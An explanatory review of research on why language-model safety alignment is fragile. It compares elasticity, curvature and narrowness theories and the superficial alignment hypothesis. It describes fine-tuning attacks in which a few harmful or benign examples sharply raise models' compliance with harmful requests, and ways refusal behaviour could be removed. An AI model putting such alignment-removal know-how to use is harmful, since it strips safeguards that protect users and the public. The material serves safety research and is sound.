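Fine-tuning on fewer than 400 harmful examples was enough to break Llama-2-7B-Chat's alignment, but that result doesn't show why alignment is so fragile. Ji and colleagues attribute the fragility to the ratio of pretraining data to alignment data. They argue that this ratio is so high that further training tends to return a model to its pretraining behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. Theories from 2026 don't use a ratio, and instead attribute the fragility to the curvature of the training loss or the narrowness of alignment data. They also differ on whether more alignment data would help.

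### A language model as a compressor

The elasticity theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. An efficient code uses fewer bits for likelier tokens, so a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The pretraining loss is the sum of these bits over a text, so a model that predicts a dataset better also compresses it better. The compression rate (compressed length divided by original length) can therefore stand in for the loss.

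To calculate with this idea, Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a token tree. They assume that every token is a 0 or a 1, so the tree splits in two at every step and each response is a path down it. The weight of a leaf is the probability of the response that ends there, and the weight of any higher node is the sum of the weights of the leaves below it. Because a model of finite size can't learn the whole tree, they cut it off at some depth, deeper for larger models. They then compress what is left with a Huffman code, a standard method that gives common items the shortest codes.

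Dataset size enters when a model trains on several datasets together. Each node in the combined tree then has the weight

p(node) = Σ |Dᵢ| × pᵢ(node) / Σ |Dᵢ|

where |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i and pᵢ is the node's weight in that dataset alone. This is an average in which large datasets count for more.

Some datasets are easier to compress than others, so the theorem uses a normalised rate, log M − γ, where γ is the compression rate and M is the number of leaves. A code that treated all leaves as equally likely would need log M, so the normalised rate measures how much the model saves over that code. Larger values therefore mean better compression, although Ji and colleagues describe smaller values as better. The loss itself is simpler to follow because it rises whenever the fit gets worse.

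### The factor of k

The theorem concerns three datasets: pretraining data D₁, alignment data D₂, and a perturbation D₃, which is the data someone uses for further fine-tuning. The data ratio k = |D₁|/|D₂| is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂| is very small. As l increases,

rate of change on alignment data = Θ(k × rate of change on pretraining data)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The constant depends on α, the shape parameter of the distribution that the proof assumes for the leaf weights. Ji and colleagues interpret this to mean that fine-tuning worsens the fit to both datasets, and worsens the fit to alignment data about k times as fast.

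A model with 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 100 million tokens of alignment data has k = 100,000. Fine-tuning it on another million tokens gives l = 0.01. If this changes the loss on pretraining text by a millionth of a bit per token, which no benchmark would detect, then with a constant of 1 the loss on alignment data changes by 0.1 bits per token. If that change is an increase, a particular 50-token refusal loses 5 bits of log-probability and becomes 32 times less likely.

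Multiplying each change by the size of its dataset gives 10 million bits in both cases. This equality is the basis for an analogy with two springs joined end to end, in which dataset size corresponds to stiffness and the change in KL divergence between the model and the dataset corresponds to stretch. The same force passes through both springs, and each stretches by the force divided by its stiffness. If one spring is 100,000 times as stiff as the other and the pair is stretched by a metre, the stiff one stretches by a hundredth of a millimetre and the soft one by the rest. The analogy is limited because a spring recoils when released, whereas a model's parameters stay where they are until training resumes.

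### Problems with the derivation

Ji and colleagues have both fits worsening together, but their own premises rule this out. A model that fits the union of pretraining and alignment data as well as possible is at the minimum of k × L₁ + L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are its average losses on the two datasets. Near a minimum, a small shift leaves the total unchanged to first order, so

k × ΔL₁ + ΔL₂ = 0, and therefore ΔL₂ = −k × ΔL₁

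The factor of k is exact here, but the two losses move in opposite directions. The published proof gives both changes the same sign because it omits a term that, for pretraining data, is as large as the result itself.

With the sign corrected, the theory describes rebound rather well. In the example, fine-tuning that raises the loss on alignment data by 0.1 bits per token lowers the loss on pretraining text by a millionth of a bit, so the model has moved back toward pretraining. But fine-tuning doesn't always raise the alignment loss. By the same calculation, that loss falls slightly for the independent datasets that the theorem assumes, because unrelated text spreads the model's probability over more responses. The content of the fine-tuning data therefore matters as well as the quantity, since fine-tuning erodes alignment in this model only if its data gives too little weight to the responses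 that alignment data favours.

Another problem is that the ratio between the two rates can be large even when both rates are small. In the proof's formulas, the rate for pretraining data shrinks as 1/k² and the rate for alignment data as 1/k, so raising k increases the ratio while reducing both rates. A million extra tokens are only one part in ten million of the union, and with α = 2 the formula gives a change in the alignment loss of less than a ten-millionth of a bit. That is far too small to explain how a model can lose its safety training after a hundred examples.

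### The assumptions behind it

Ji and colleagues name the assumed distribution of leaf weights as the main limitation of their theory. They use a Pareto distribution, which has a minimum value, and assume that its shape parameter α is large. When the weights are scaled to average 1, the minimum is (α − 1)/α. At α = 10, every possible response, including gibberish, would have at least 90% of the average probability in every dataset. Real alignment data doesn't fit this assumption, since it may contain no harmful answers at all.

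In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found large differences between fine-tuning datasets of equal size, although under the assumption of independence only dataset size should matter. They ranked 15,000 harmless instruction-following examples by gradient size, roughly how much each one would change the model's parameters, and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 at a time. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the highest-gradient examples, but only to 5.8% with examples near the median.

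Fine-tuning on the high-gradient examples also left the model closer to its pretrained version and further from its aligned one, as measured by KL divergence. This fits the idea of a pull toward pretraining, but both runs had the same k and the same number of examples, so quantity can't explain the difference. The high-gradient examples were typically tasks with very short answers, which clashed with the aligned model's wordier style.

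The theorem's most serious simplification is that it ignores the order of training. It describes one model fitted to all the data at once, whereas developers pretrain first and align afterwards. Suppose that 10% of the responses to some kind of dangerous request are refusals in the pretraining data, and that all of them are in the alignment data. If the two were mixed at 100,000 to 1, the refusal rate would rise from 10% to about 10.001%, so there would be almost no alignment to undo. Actual models refuse far more often than that, partly because they are trained on the refusals last.

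The mixture also depends on how much of the pretraining data concerns the behaviour in question. If only 10 million pretraining tokens concern this kind of request, compared with 100 million alignment tokens, the same average gives a refusal rate of 92%. The relevant ratio would then be 0.1, although k for the whole model would still be 100,000.

### Alignment data when the model writes it

Even if the theorem held exactly, k would be a ratio of data, not compute. Training for ten passes over the same 100 million alignment tokens takes ten times as much compute as one pass, but k stays at 100,000.

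The number of alignment tokens is less clear when the alignment training is itself on-policy reinforcement learning, because the model writes the tokens and the training signal comes from the reward. Suppose a developer takes 100,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, has the model make 16 attempts of 1,000 tokens at each prompt, and grades the safety of each attempt as pass or fail. Counting the prompts gives 10 million alignment tokens and a k of 1,000,000, while counting the attempts gives 1.6 billion tokens and a k of 6,250. The rewards carry at most 1.6 million bits, compared with tens of trillions in the pretraining text.

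The attempts seem the natural choice for a theory about text, but their number says little about what the model learns from them. On average, imitating its own unselected output gives a model no push in any direction, because it already assigns that output the right probabilities. The push comes entirely from the reward. If training includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result gives each response x the probability

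p(x) × e^(R(x)/β) / Z

where p is the starting model, R is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Lowering β moves this target further from the starting model without adding a single token of data.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) similarly describes reinforcement learning as shifting probability among things a model can already do. On that view, safety training makes existing refusals more likely but leaves the ability to write harmful content in place. The shift can still extend well past the first few tokens of a response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for training reasoning models to be safe with verifiable rewards, produced high KL divergence from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts, but low divergence on general prompts. The number of tokens used in alignment training would not reveal how far the shift extends.

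### How harmless updates drift

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins with the puzzle of why fine-tuning on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, can damage safety. A model has billions of parameters, and alignment appears to depend on relatively few directions, meaning particular combinations of parameter changes. The paper first calculates that if fine-tuning moved the parameters in a random direction, the sensitive directions would receive about d/n of the squared length of the update, where d is the number of sensitive directions and n the number of parameters. For 1,000 sensitive directions and 7 billion parameters, that is one part in 7 million, so harmless fine-tuning should almost never be dangerous.

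Real training doesn't move in a random direction, or even in a constant one. Consider a network with two parameters, x and y, which both start at zero. Only y affects safety, and the alignment loss is ½λy², where λ measures how sharply safety falls off. Let the fine-tuning loss be

−x + xy

At the start this loss has no slope in the y direction, so training changes only x, and an engineer who checked only the first update would wrongly conclude that the task was safe. But the slope in y equals x, so as x grows, training starts to change y too. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2, which makes the alignment loss λt⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the alignment loss by 16.

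Springer and colleagues extend this to large networks with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how much the model's outputs change when its parameters move slightly in each direction. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned model, H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, and P the projection onto the d most sensitive directions. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

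1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first update hardly touches the sensitive directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The fine-tuning loss bends the path toward them: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, where γ is a positive number.

With very small training steps, the parameters move in time t by

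−tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

The first term nearly vanishes in the sensitive directions because of initial orthogonality. Curvature coupling keeps the second term from vanishing, so the drift grows as t², where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The alignment loss is about half the square of the drift, weighted by F, so it grows at least as fast as γ²t⁴/8 while these approximations hold. If fine-tuning overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, as it may with overtly harmful data, the loss grows in proportion to t² even without curvature.

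On this account, a defence that removes the sensitive part of the first gradient protects the model only briefly, unless it keeps recalculating which directions are sensitive. Weakening the coupling γ would also help only modestly. If the fourth-power law held all the way to failure, the time to reach a given alignment loss would be proportional to 1/√γ, so a coupling 100 times weaker would delay failure only tenfold.

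### How far the evidence supports the geometry

The law applies only when training lasts long enough for the curved drift to overtake any small initial overlap, but not so long that the approximation breaks down. The proof also leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small enough. The two-parameter example avoids this problem because its alignment loss has no cubic part, but that isn't guaranteed for a real network.

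The law doesn't describe the later stages of fine-tuning either, when damage can level off. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from 0% to 67%, and using 5,000 raised it only to 68%.

Springer and colleagues checked the first part of their condition and found that a few directions did dominate the curvature throughout the network. They did not measure the curvature coupling because they judged it too computationally demanding. Their main experiment used an overlap score, which multiplies the change in the weights after fine-tuning by F on both sides to estimate how far the model moved in sensitive directions. This score can show that models that moved further in those directions became less safe, but not that curvature caused that movement.

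Researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on several small datasets and had another model grade the harmfulness of its answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The average score was 1.11 before fine-tuning. It rose to 1.38 after 100 mathematics problems, 3.65 after 100 examples of bad medical advice, and 4.51 after 100 overtly harmful examples. The number of examples alone can't explain these differences. The overlap score mostly distinguished the datasets, but it failed on 100 ordinary-looking instructions that other researchers had picked out as damaging. These raised the harmfulness score to 3.70 but had an overlap score like that of harmless data. The relationship between overlap and harmfulness also did not hold for LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

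Bach and colleagues measured direction more directly and found that, in the final layer, their high-gradient examples pushed the parameters toward the pretrained model more than moderate-gradient examples did. The correlations were modest, at 0.18 to 0.41, and the effect was absent from the middle layers. Sensitive directions probably explain some of the damage, but neither experiment shows how much comes from the curved drift that produces the theory's fourth-power law.

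### Narrow alignment data

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tackle the order of training, which the elasticity theorem ignores. They define S as the probability that a model gives an aligned response and calculate how a step of SFT changes it. In the simplest case, with one-token responses and no spillover from one response to another, the change is proportional to

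S(1 − S) × [drive − S × A + (1 − S) × B]

The drive is positive if the new training data resembles the model's aligned responses more than its misaligned ones. A and B measure how narrow the aligned and misaligned responses are, respectively. Each is the sum of squared probabilities within its group. A equals 1 if the model always refuses in the same way and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten refusals.

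When S is close to 1, the A term dominates the rebound and pulls the model away from alignment. To make room for new data, SFT lowers the probability of responses the model already favours, most sharply when that probability is concentrated in a few of them. A model with ten varied refusals would therefore rebound a tenth as much as one with a single stock refusal. The same term pulls a misaligned model towards alignment, which helps explain why a little benign training can quickly repair it.

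Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on the same prompts, with responses that ranged from one fixed sentence to answers in ten different styles. The models started with matched safety rates, but those trained on narrower responses lost their safety faster, even when the later fine-tuning data had nothing to do with safety. This is evidence against relying on data volume alone, although the varied responses also contained more text and more content than the fixed sentence.

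They also varied the length of the alignment stage, and later fine-tuning quickly returned safety to baseline at every length. But the models still differed from the base model. In one set of Gemma-2-2B runs, the base model gave the safe training responses an average log-probability of −1.38 per token. Models whose behaviour had returned to baseline still gave them −1.15 if they had received 128 steps of alignment training and −1.04 if they had received 1,024. The models with longer alignment training also relearned safe behaviour faster. Extra training therefore had a lasting effect without making the behaviour noticeably harder to remove, and a pull toward pretraining doesn't explain that effect by itself.

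The theory covers only SFT on limited data, and it assumes that the way training on one response affects others stays roughly stable. Huang and colleagues couldn't directly measure the forces it describes in models of this size, so their experiments test the direction of its predictions, not their magnitude.

### What the theories predict

A developer with 10 trillion pretraining tokens and 100 million alignment tokens could expand either post-training or the alignment data itself tenfold.

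| Theory | Post-training grows tenfold, alignment data fixed | Alignment data grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity (Ji and colleagues) | k stays at 100,000, so no added resistance | k falls to 10,000, so more resistance relative to pretraining |
| Curvature (Springer and colleagues) | No fixed effect; extra task training may itself cause drift | No benefit unless the sensitive directions become flatter or the coupling weaker |
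| Narrowness (Huang and colleagues) | No fixed effect | Less rebound if the new responses are more varied |

In the first case, no theory implies that total post-training compute protects alignment. If the additional task training comes after the alignment stage, it acts as a perturbation. A trillion tokens of RLVR would make l equal to 10,000, but the elasticity theorem requires l to be much less than 1. Under the geometric account, such a run could drift into sensitive directions even if every task is harmless. If the alignment stage comes last, the earlier task training could still affect the curvature around the final model, but the theory gives no reason to expect more training to reduce it.

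The second case separates the theories more clearly. Elasticity predicts a tenfold improvement only in how fast the alignment fit changes relative to the pretraining fit. In the proof's formulas, each token of later fine-tuning changes the alignment loss by an absolute amount roughly proportional to 1/|D₁|, regardless of the size of the alignment dataset. The spring analogy is ambiguous, since more alignment data means a stiffer spring but also one that training has stretched further. Ji and colleagues report the second effect in their experiments, where more heavily aligned models declined faster at first.

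The geometric account has no variable for the amount of alignment training, because it assumes that the aligned model starts with the best possible performance on every alignment skill. More data could help only indirectly, by changing the curvature. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* gives another reason to doubt that more data alone would help. It proves that the updates stay concentrated on the first tokens throughout training, so ten times as many ordinary refusals would still leave the later part of a harmful answer almost unchanged.

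An experimenter could test these predictions by expanding an alignment dataset tenfold in two ways, once with more examples in the same few refusal templates and once with varied responses of the same total length, and then comparing how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the alignment in each model. The elasticity theorem does not distinguish between the two expansions, while the narrowness theory predicts that alignment from the varied one will resist fine-tuning better. Measuring the curvature coupling in both models would also show whether any gain came from the geometry that Springer and colleagues describe.

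## The superficial alignment hypothesis and attempts to measure it

Elasticity and competing accounts concern what later training does to an aligned model, but an older debate is about how much alignment adds to the base model. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If so, they reasoned, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. The popular argument that alignment is shallow goes further, inferring that alignment is easy to remove because it is easy to add.

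### A thousand examples

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens in all, and used no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of the leading assistants of April 2023. They preferred LIMA's answer, or had no preference, in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. When a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was fine-tuned on up to 16 times as much data, ChatGPT did not rate its answers higher, but more varied prompts and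 better responses did improve the ratings.

The results for safety were weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples involved a harmful or toxic request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog without leaving a trace, the model recommended a sedating antihistamine. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledged that an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak response. Their experiment is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to learn to answer like an assistant, but it doesn't show that so few can make a model safe.

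### Few parameters, or only a prompt

The small number of parameters that need to change also supports the hypothesis. Adapters such as LoRA usually train less than 1% as many parameters as the model contains, and the 13-number update that taught a model school mathematics is an extreme case. Huang and colleagues cite a safety version of the hypothesis, which attributes safety gains to small reorientations of a model's decision directions.

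A third line of support comes from comparing models' token predictions, without changing their parameters. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used aligned models to answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing the most likely token. At each position, they checked how the base model ranked that token given the same preceding text. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens whose ranks differed most were mostly related to style, such as "Thank" and "However", or safety, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The differences shrank as a response went on.

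These percentages can understate the change, because the base model predicted each token from the aligned model's preceding text, not its own. A token outside the base model's top three has a probability of at most 25%. If a 200-token answer contains 15 such tokens, the base model has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of sampling all 15, even when given the aligned model's text before each one. Changing a few tokens can therefore make a very different response likely.

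Lin and colleagues then tried to align base models with a prompt they called URIAL. The 1,011-token prompt consists of general instructions and three sample conversations. In one sample, the user asks about torturing a friend who stole money, and the assistant consoles the user and suggests something better. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5.

| Base model | Simple template: overall / safety | URIAL: overall / safety | Fine-tuned version: overall / safety |
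|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 / 1.57 | 4.33 / 4.29 | 4.47 / 5.00 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 / 1.50 | 4.74 / 4.96 | 4.67 / 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 / 4.92 | 4.44 / 4.75 |

With the two stronger base models, the prompt matched or beat fine-tuning overall. Lin and colleagues did not recommend prompting as a general replacement for fine-tuning, since coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need it. Their 200 safety prompts tested how the models ordinarily respond to harmful requests, so the results don't show how well the prompted models would resist an attacker who adapts.

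### Measuring the addition in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that all three lines of support amount to one claim: a short program can turn a base model into a good performer on a task. They define a task T by its possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring outputs. The task's complexity at a target score δ is

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

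A program that solved school mathematics problems with no outside help would have to contain everything from English grammar to arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional version gives the program free access to a model's weights, θ:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can read θ

The difference between a task's complexity without a pretrained model and its complexity with one is the information that the model contains about the task. The hypothesis claims that for many useful tasks, complexity is high without the model and low with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no cut-off for "low" and instead plot the best score they could reach at each program length.

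No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs and treated the length of each as an upper bound on the shortest length. Some programs put a stored prompt in front of every question. Others store training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering, and others store the parameters of a trained adapter. The length includes the Python script and everything it stores, but not standard software libraries. The programs use the model itself to compress any stored text. Prompts gave the best scores at the shortest lengths, stored examples in the middle range, and adapters at the longest.

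They tested three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, on school mathematics (GSM8K), English-to-French translation, and IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check, such as avoiding commas. Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved 2.6% to 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 545 bytes (4,358 bits), most of it the script itself, brought Olmo3 32B to 72.2%, and a program of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%. In translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

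The pretrained models needed much longer programs to reach their best scores:

| Pretrained model and task | Best score | Program length at which the score levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 7B, mathematics | 67.6% | 5 × 10⁶ bits (0.6 megabytes) |
| Olmo3 7B, instructions | 68.5% | 2.5 × 10⁷ bits (3.1 megabytes) |
| SmolLM3 3B, mathematics | 58.4% | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes) |

Post-training raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score to 82.8%, but its larger effect was to shorten the program needed for high performance. The post-trained models' scores improved little once programs exceeded about 10⁴ bits (1.25 kilobytes), and Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that less than a kilobyte is enough for high performance. They note that both models' post-training included training data for the mathematics and instruction tests, which could explain part of the drop in program length.

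The 6.2-gigabyte figure probably far overstates the true complexity. It is about the size of SmolLM3 itself, which has 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the program probably contains a complete set of fine-tuned weights. But the mathematics dataset takes only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program under 4 megabytes should be able to produce the same weights by storing the data and repeating the fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the same reasoning to criticise earlier work that compressed fine-tuning updates to one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3, such an update would be about 100 times larger than the dataset.

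Post-training made strong performance much easier to reach, although it was a small stage by volume. SmolLM3 was pretrained on 8 trillion tokens and post-trained on 37.5 billion unique tokens, 0.5% as many. For Olmo3 7B, the figures are 5.93 trillion and 45 billion, or 0.8%. Program length can't replace the compute ratio because it measures only the finished program, not the computation used to find a good prompt or train a tiny adapter.

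### Gains that keep growing

If post-training only taught a format, its benefits should run out after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on growing datasets for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps of reasoning. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D as a power law:

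P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. On this curve, each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, 2^(1/b). Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the law must fail eventually, but it held over the range they tested, which went up to several thousand examples per task.

They then sorted Llama-3 models' mistakes by type. Improvements in format levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling. Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned one Llama-3 8B model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The first solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems using LIMA's grading prompt, it chose the first model's answer in 84.4% of cases and the second's in 0.24%. A judge that rewards a chatbot's manner can miss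 most of what further training adds, which may explain why LIMA's scores stopped improving with more data.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition already allows for this, because a higher target score may require a longer program. The two results are compatible, since several thousand worked problems can add real skill and still contain a tiny amount of information compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. The power law does rule out the stronger claim that a handful of examples provides everything post-training has to offer.

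Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on post-training, accepts that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining but rejects the word "superficial". *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, compares the base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the start of a season. The team then improves the aerodynamics and other systems all year, and the best teams gain more from this work than from a new chassis. Lambert's team raised the average score of a small open model from 35 to 48 by changing only what came after the bulk of pretraining.

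Lambert's main evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Developers once tried to teach models mathematics with up to 14 million supervised examples, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can now do far better. Lambert infers that the training mostly strengthens behaviour already latent in the base model, since so few problems could hardly teach a model that much mathematics. But the resulting long chains of reasoning do change what the model can do in practice. A token-level comparison in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also suggests that reasoning ability is less superficial than earlier work on chat models implied.

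### Restyling and changes inside the network

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment consists of choosing different words. They froze every layer of the Llama-2 base models except the output layer, the matrix that converts the network's final internal state into a score for each possible next token. They trained that layer to imitate Llama-2-Chat's token probabilities. Because the rest of the network stayed the same, they counted any alignment this recovered as superficial "token restyling".

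Restyling recovered all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, 78% of the improvement in truthfulness, and 58% of the improvement in mathematics. In one mathematics problem, which asked for the cost of a bakery order, the base model just added up the prices per dozen. The restyled model worked through the quantities as the chat model did, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Restyling also brought the KL divergence from the aligned model close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens of a response, but left it higher in later tokens.

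Safety therefore looks like the most superficial part of alignment by this measure. But the experiment shows only that a new output layer can imitate Llama-2-Chat's safe answers on these tests. It does not show that Llama-2-Chat's own safety training works through the output layer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to define only changes to the output layer as superficial. When they trained that layer alone on Olmo3 7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate.

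Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked inside the network more directly. The study tested six base models and their post-trained versions on whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, and on whether a negated statement such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true. Laubrock scored the answers with d′, a measure from psychology that is 0 for guessing, positive for correct discrimination, and negative when a judge tends to get things backwards. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states, could usually tell the two classes apart well, whether or not the models' answers did.

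Post-training lowered d′ for answers about authorship by 0.34 on average. For answers about negated statements, however, SFT raised the d′ of Apertus, an open Swiss model, from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest value the test allowed. The probes were already at that maximum before SFT, so the model had the information but was using it wrongly. The result for negated statements fits the superficial alignment hypothesis.

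The location of the change fits the hypothesis less well. Laubrock built hybrid models from the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of another. On authorship judgments of textbook summaries, Apertus scored 0.43 before SFT and −0.04 after it. A hybrid that took the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT version scored 0.59. The reverse hybrid scored −0.50, although three quarters of its layers came from the base model. In OLMo 2, the first six SFT layers were enough to reproduce the full drop in score. For negated statements, the important changes were in the middle layers.

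These hybrids show which weights carry the difference, but not where the network computes it. Some also scored outside the range of the two models that supplied their layers, and the early SFT layers did not reproduce the effect on short chat messages. Laubrock therefore also swapped internal states between versions at selected words. From about the middle of the network onward, only the states at the positions after the text carried the change. In earlier layers, the text's own states sometimes mattered too, and in OLMo 2 they carried up to 82% of the improvement on negated statements. Post-training mostly changed how these models used what they already represented, but the change occurred well before the final layers.

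### From a small addition to an easy removal

Most of this research studies how models adapt to tasks, not alignment in the safety sense. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they call models "adapted" to a task instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with the AI safety literature, and keep the hypothesis's name only for historical reasons. Their tests cover mathematics, translation and instruction following, which don't show whether a model will refuse a dangerous request. Learning an assistant's format can make a model less safe. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the LIMA examples, the average harmfulness score of its answers to harmful requests rose from 3.84 to 4.63, while Llama-2-Chat scored 1.00.

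A small addition to the fine-tuning data can also have a large effect. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who wrote a news text. The labels raised sensitivity (d′) on newspaper articles from −0.06 to 2.18, but lowered it on chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58, because the features that mark AI writing in news mislead in chats. The probes for the texts themselves barely changed. The amount of training data did not determine whether the new behaviour would be right in an unfamiliar setting.

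Alignment produced by prompting is easier to remove than alignment produced by fine-tuning, even when the measured behaviour is almost the same. Llama-2-70B scored 4.96 for safety with Lin and colleagues' prompt and 5.00 after Meta's fine-tuning, so a short program can produce that behaviour from the base model. Anyone who controls the input can remove the prompted alignment by deleting 1,011 tokens, with no training, whereas permanently removing the fine-tuned alignment requires changing the weights.

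In terms of task complexity, the hypothesis and the removal claim concern different quantities:

- **Adding alignment:** C(aligned behaviour | base weights)
- **Removing alignment:** C(unsafe behaviour | aligned weights)

A change that a short program can make may still be hard to reverse. The instruction "set every weight to zero" takes only a few bytes, but a developer without a backup would have to repeat the pretraining to undo it. Current alignment training doesn't erase a model this way, and it usually leaves most harmful knowledge in place, but this doesn't follow from the added program being short.

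For many current models the second quantity seems low. Qi and colleagues broke Llama-2-7B-Chat with a hundred harmful examples. At 200 tokens per example and an assumed 2 bits per token, those would take 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. This estimate comes from the attack and doesn't measure how much Meta's alignment training added. If a base model lacked the knowledge to answer a dangerous request, an attacker would have to supply that knowledge, and the program could be long even if the model's alignment consisted of one stock refusal.

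Even a direct measurement of the second quantity would leave out the work of finding the program. Suppose a developer scrambled a model's weights with a secret 256-bit key. Anyone with the key could restore the model using a very short program, but an attacker without it would face about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. Ordinary alignment differs from encryption because fine-tuning on harmful answers gives an attacker a useful direction at every step. The example shows only that a short program for restoring unsafe behaviour can be hard to find. Researchers therefore have to attack the model to measure how much work it takes to remove its alignment.

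There is evidence that refusals depend on a small part of the network. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, takes this as support for the view that some refusal behaviour is modular, but not as proof that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model. An attacker who disabled that part might stop the refusals without changing how the model behaves as an agent or whether it answers honestly.

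A compact change can also be easy to put back. Chen and colleagues took a model that had lost its safety training through fine-tuning and attached the output-layer adjustment they had extracted earlier. This restored 88% of the lost alignment without reducing the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A company that hosts a model could use this repair after a customer's fine-tuning damaged the model, but someone running a downloaded copy could leave the adjustment out.

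## Experiments that undo alignment with a little fine-tuning

Researchers began testing fine-tuning attacks in earnest in 2023, when Meta released its Llama 2 chat models and OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned both models on small sets of harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then tested them on 330 other requests. After training on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with most of the test requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with half of them after ten examples and 80% after either fifty or a hundred.

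They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary instruction-following data, as a company might when adapting a model to its own product. This made the models less safe too, but the effect was much smaller.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ordinary instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
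| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Ordinary instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |

Harmless fine-tuning weakened some refusals more than others. In both models, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety data may have covered these subjects less well, or that the pretraining data may be responsible. A single figure for how much fine-tuning it takes to undo a model's alignment leaves out a good deal of this variation.

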